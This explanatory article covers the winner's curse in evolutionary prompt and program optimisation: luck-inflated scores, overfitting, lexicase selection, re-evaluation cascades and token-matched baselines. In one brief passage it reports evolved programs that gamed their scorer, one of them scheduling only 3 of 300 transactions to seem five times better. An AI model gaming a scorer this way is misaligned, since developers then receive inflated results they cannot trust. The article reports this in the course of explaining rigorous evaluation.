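A fitness score usually comes from a limited number of questions, so part of it is chance. The questions may happen to suit the prompt, or the model may guess correctly more often than usual. A search that keeps the highest scorer tends to keep a prompt that had good luck, so the winning score overstates the prompt's quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even when the evaluator has no bug, bias or loophole.

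### The best of 200 equal prompts

Suppose a population has 200 prompts, and with any of them the model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. The evaluator scores each prompt on its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 200 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt should therefore score about 70 + 2.75 × 4.6, or 83%. (The exact figure is nearer 82%, because the scores only roughly follow a bell curve.) Its true accuracy is still 70%.

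With 1,000 questions per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the expected best score to 74%. Adding prompts has a smaller effect. With 2,000 prompts and 100 questions each, the expected best score is 86%.

Most searches score every prompt on the same questions. An easy set then raises all the scores together, which gives no prompt an advantage, and only errors that differ between prompts can produce a false winner. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' errors, the expected best score is

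70 + 2.75 × 4.6 × √(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.75, that is 76%. But the shared error remains. A given set of questions typically moves all 200 scores up or down together by about 4 points, and comparing the prompts with one another can't reveal that shift.

Sharing questions also makes comparisons more reliable. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, give the variance of the difference between two candidates' scores on the same k questions as

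(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2σ_ab)/k,

where σ_a² and σ_b² are the variances of each candidate's result on one question and σ_ab is their covariance. Separate sets of questions remove the last term. In the example, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is 6.5 points with separate questions and 3.2 with shared ones. Luo and colleagues replayed finished searches to see how often an evaluator with only 60 questions per program ranked two closely matched programs correctly. It did so for 73% of pairs when the programs shared their questions and for 67% when they didn't.

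Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score usually reflects both quality and luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate how much of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e is that of the errors that differ between them, the real share is

s²/(s² + e²).

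Suppose the candidates' real quality has a standard deviation (s) of 2 points and the measurement error has one (e) of 4. The real share of a candidate's measured lead is then 2²/(2² + 4²), or 20%. The top scorer of four candidates would score about 4.6 points above the group's average, but its real lead would be about 0.9 points. When Hu and Tang scored rewritten instructions on 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51% across nine settings.

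### Luck and overfitting

Overfitting occurs when a search finds features that help only on the questions used for scoring. Suppose genetic programming is looking for a program that squares a number, and scores candidates on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The program

x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

gets all three right, because the extra part is zero for each of them. Given the input 3, it returns 15 instead of 9.

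A lucky prompt needn't have any such feature. In the example of 200 equal prompts, nothing in the winner's text explains its score. A winner's score drops on new questions whether the prompt was lucky or overfitted, so the drop alone doesn't show which it was.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tested possible explanations for a large drop in improvement between validation and held-out tasks. They used GEPA to evolve the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations, choosing among seven candidates by their average reward on 24 validation tasks. The chosen candidate raised that reward from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 held-out tasks, the reward rose only from 0.702 to 0.781.

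Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner from a few tasks scored by an inconsistent judge. Overfitting to the training tasks seems an unlikely explanation, even though nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers memorised from them. Those answers earned no extra reward even on the questions they came from, and they could hardly have raised the validation score, since the training and validation tasks had no topics in common.

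### How genetic programming handles fitness cases

In genetic programming, each input with a known correct output is called a fitness case. One way to limit overfitting is to draw a new random subset of cases for each generation. If the next subset contains the inputs 1, 3 and 4, the faulty squaring program loses its advantage. Scores from different subsets aren't directly comparable, so surviving candidates need new scores on each new subset.

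Held-out cases give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality only if they play no part in choosing the winner. If the developer compares ten finalists on them and reports the best score, that score is again biased upward. Ten prompts that are all truly 70% accurate, scored on 1,000 fresh questions each, would have a best score of about 72%.

Lexicase selection changes how cases determine the parents. It never adds up a total score. To choose one parent, it works like this:

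1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the cases.
2. Take the first case and keep only the candidates with the best result on it.
3. Repeat with the next case until one candidate is left.
4. If the cases run out first, choose at random among those remaining.

In the earlier GEPA example, prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, B solves 1 and 2, and C solves only 4. If lexicase selection uses problem 4 first, C becomes the parent. If any other problem comes first, C is eliminated, and problem 3 eventually eliminates B. A is therefore the parent 75% of the time and C 25%, the same as under GEPA's rule. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) explains that the random order allows specialists with lower average scores to become parents.

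This preserves variety, and *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) cites evidence that lexicase selection finds more solutions than tournament selection, and that its solutions generalise better. The filtering can take many comparisons, but *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes that running the programs usually takes more computation. Down-sampled lexicase reduces both by using only some of the cases.

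Lexicase may be less suitable for prompts, because a language model can get a question right by guessing. If the model guesses on a four-option question with each of 20 prompts, about five prompts will pass by luck. Filtering on groups of questions instead of single questions should reduce this problem. Aenugu and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems*, used a batch version to evolve sets of classification rules. It produced more general rules, which generalised better when data were missing.

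### A lucky score that never expires

Suppose a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% scores 83% and the search never tests it again. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 75% then has to get at least 84 of 100 questions right to replace it, and it has about a 2% chance of doing so. If both prompts answered 100 fresh questions, the better one would score higher about three times in four. If the search never rechecks scores, it can therefore keep a mediocre prompt indefinitely, much as an outdated difficulty score can keep an easy problem in DéjàQ's archive.

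GEPA works this way, since it records a candidate's validation scores when it finds the candidate and doesn't update them. Hu and Tang studied a simpler loop in which a model writes four new versions of its own instruction and keeps the best if it beats the current one. The loop used the same questions in every generation. After 11 to 20 generations, luck had inflated the current instruction's score, relative to the starting instruction's, by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

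It is less clear that this blocked good candidates. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, so too high a threshold mostly rejected harmful changes. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new questions each generation, and the final gain did not increase. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't reliably help either.

Re-evaluation is more clearly useful for choosing the final winner. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise several model calls to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds by their scores on an old maths competition, and the winners scored more than 10 points lower on the following year's. A simple majority vote over several answers lost only about 5 points, so the new test was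 probably harder, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. The winning scaffolds' scores on the old competition also fell when Gideoni and colleagues evaluated them ten times.

Their remedy is an evaluation cascade, which scores every candidate with a few evaluations, then gives the top 20% many more. They estimate that this takes half as much computation as testing every candidate thoroughly.

### How large the gap is for evolved prompts

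Hu and Tang also ran GEPA and compared its validation scores with accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The table shows gains in percentage points, including those from two tests in which GEPA started from a prompt it had already evolved. The Banking77 task is to sort bank customers' questions into categories.

| Task | Starting prompt | Validation questions | Gain on validation | Gain on held-out questions |
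|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Basic | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | Basic | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | Basic | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC | Already evolved | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| TREC | Already evolved | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77 | Already evolved | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Banking77 | Already evolved | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

More validation questions made the reported gains more accurate but didn't reliably produce better prompts. In longer runs with equal numbers of evaluations, GEPA tried 91 candidates with 16 validation questions and nine with 256. The held-out gains on TREC were 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256. Trying more candidates apparently made up for the less accurate scores.

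Scoring the simpler loop's starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias in the reported result on average. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so measuring a small gain takes several hundred questions.

Gaps are often smaller than the largest ones in the table. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), which studies prompts that extract information from clinical notes, reports similar results on the 150 notes used for refinement and on 150 others.

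*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the best prompt's own score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, was on average 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value. This sometimes made a tie or small loss against the default prompt look like a gain. Not all of those 1 to 3 points are luck, though, because the reference value averages over the shortlisted prompts with nearly equal weights.

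Developers can also estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, most of them from optimisers. They measured accuracy on whichever group of comments had the lowest accuracy. The best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points.

To find the chance level, they repeatedly resampled the test comments and recalculated every prompt's gain. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's original gain, leaving only random variation, and recorded the highest result. These highest results averaged 2.7 points, so the best prompt had gained less than luck alone would usually give.

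The same check supported a gain on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. The best prompt gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance. Four prompts, two of them from MultiNLI, produced significant gains for the weakest group. But when Marchenko and Somov tried these four on two other language models, none of the gains held.

### Saving evaluations for the final choice

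A search uses evaluations to guide its next candidates and to choose the final winner. Luo and colleagues' method, EvalAlloc, treats these as separate jobs. In their experiments, two existing evolution systems each proposed about 80 agent programs, with 300 questions available to score them:

1. The first ten programs answer all 300 questions. Their results show which questions best separate programs, and a statistical model learns to predict missing results.
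2. Each later program answers 60 questions, including 54 that all the later programs share. The statistical model estimates its score on the rest.
3. After the search, the programs answer more questions in rounds. The best 30 continue after 30 questions, the best 15 after 60, and the best eight after 120. Those eight answer all 300, and the highest scorer wins.

The search itself uses 10 × 300 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 of a possible 24,000 evaluations. Including the final rounds, EvalAlloc used 52% as many evaluations as full scoring in one evolution system and 47% as many in the other. Its average scores on new questions were slightly higher, at 70.8% against 69.7% in the first system and 72.3% against 70.9% in the second, but with only three runs per setting and large variation between them, these differences could be due to chance. The saving in evaluations is clearer. The saving in tokens was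 smaller, with EvalAlloc using 65% as many as full scoring in the first system, because it concentrates on stronger programs and more informative questions, which tend to use more tokens per evaluation.

Skipping the final rounds in the first system lowered the average score by 1.7 points. Even when the search used no feedback, choosing the final program by testing the whole collection in rounds gave 67.8%, compared with 50.4% for taking the last program. In the second system the improvement was smaller, from 59.1% to 64.0%.

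### Did evolution produce the gain?

A gain that persists on new questions is real, but evolution may not have caused it. Many attempts can produce a good candidate even if none builds on another. The appropriate control is independent sampling, where a model writes every candidate from the task description alone and the best one is kept.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually give this control too small a budget. The paper compares the control with three evolutionary methods on five programming and mathematical tasks. On average, an evolutionary proposal used nearly six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt contained the current program and some earlier ones. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gave evolution a much larger token budget.

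With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves spreading points out inside a triangle.

These figures exclude programs that exploited the scorer. On one task, the best evolved program appeared five times as good as sampling because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Without such programs, evolution's lead over sampling fell to 2%.

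Evolution's lead over sampling depends on the model and the length of the search. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead averaged 30% on the three system-design tasks. In the main comparison, sampling had almost stopped improving when the budget ran out, while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget could widen the lead.

Gideoni and colleagues tested a control between sampling and evolution. They gave the model earlier programs picked at random from those that ran, regardless of score. With $20 per problem, this control matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each. Seeing earlier attempts may therefore help even without selection for fitness.

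Luck also affects how evolutionary methods rank. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found that on one task the method with the lowest expected score from a single run had the highest expected best score from 40 runs.

Most of these experiments evolved programs, and the comparison could differ for prompts. A program that checks a circle packing uses no language-model tokens, but scoring a prompt on 100 questions takes 100 model calls. If scoring uses 50,000 tokens, an evolutionary proposal uses 25,000 and an independent sample uses 5,000, each attempt uses 75,000 tokens with evolution and 55,000 with sampling. The same token budget would then allow about 1.4 times as many attempts with sampling, compared with five times as many if scoring used no tokens.

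Other evidence suggests some gains from prompt evolution come from ordinary rewriting. When Hu and Tang started from a one-sentence instruction and used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first generation alone produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found no significant loss of accuracy when an optimiser learned from examples with wrong labels. The simplest version of that test had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, but the version that also checked prompts on validation data had only a 12% chance, so its result is weak evidence.

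To show that evolution itself improved a prompt, a developer would need to run a second search that only makes independent rewrites of the starting prompt, using the same total number of tokens as the evolutionary search, including those used for scoring. The developer would then compare the best prompt from each search on questions that neither search had used, over several runs.
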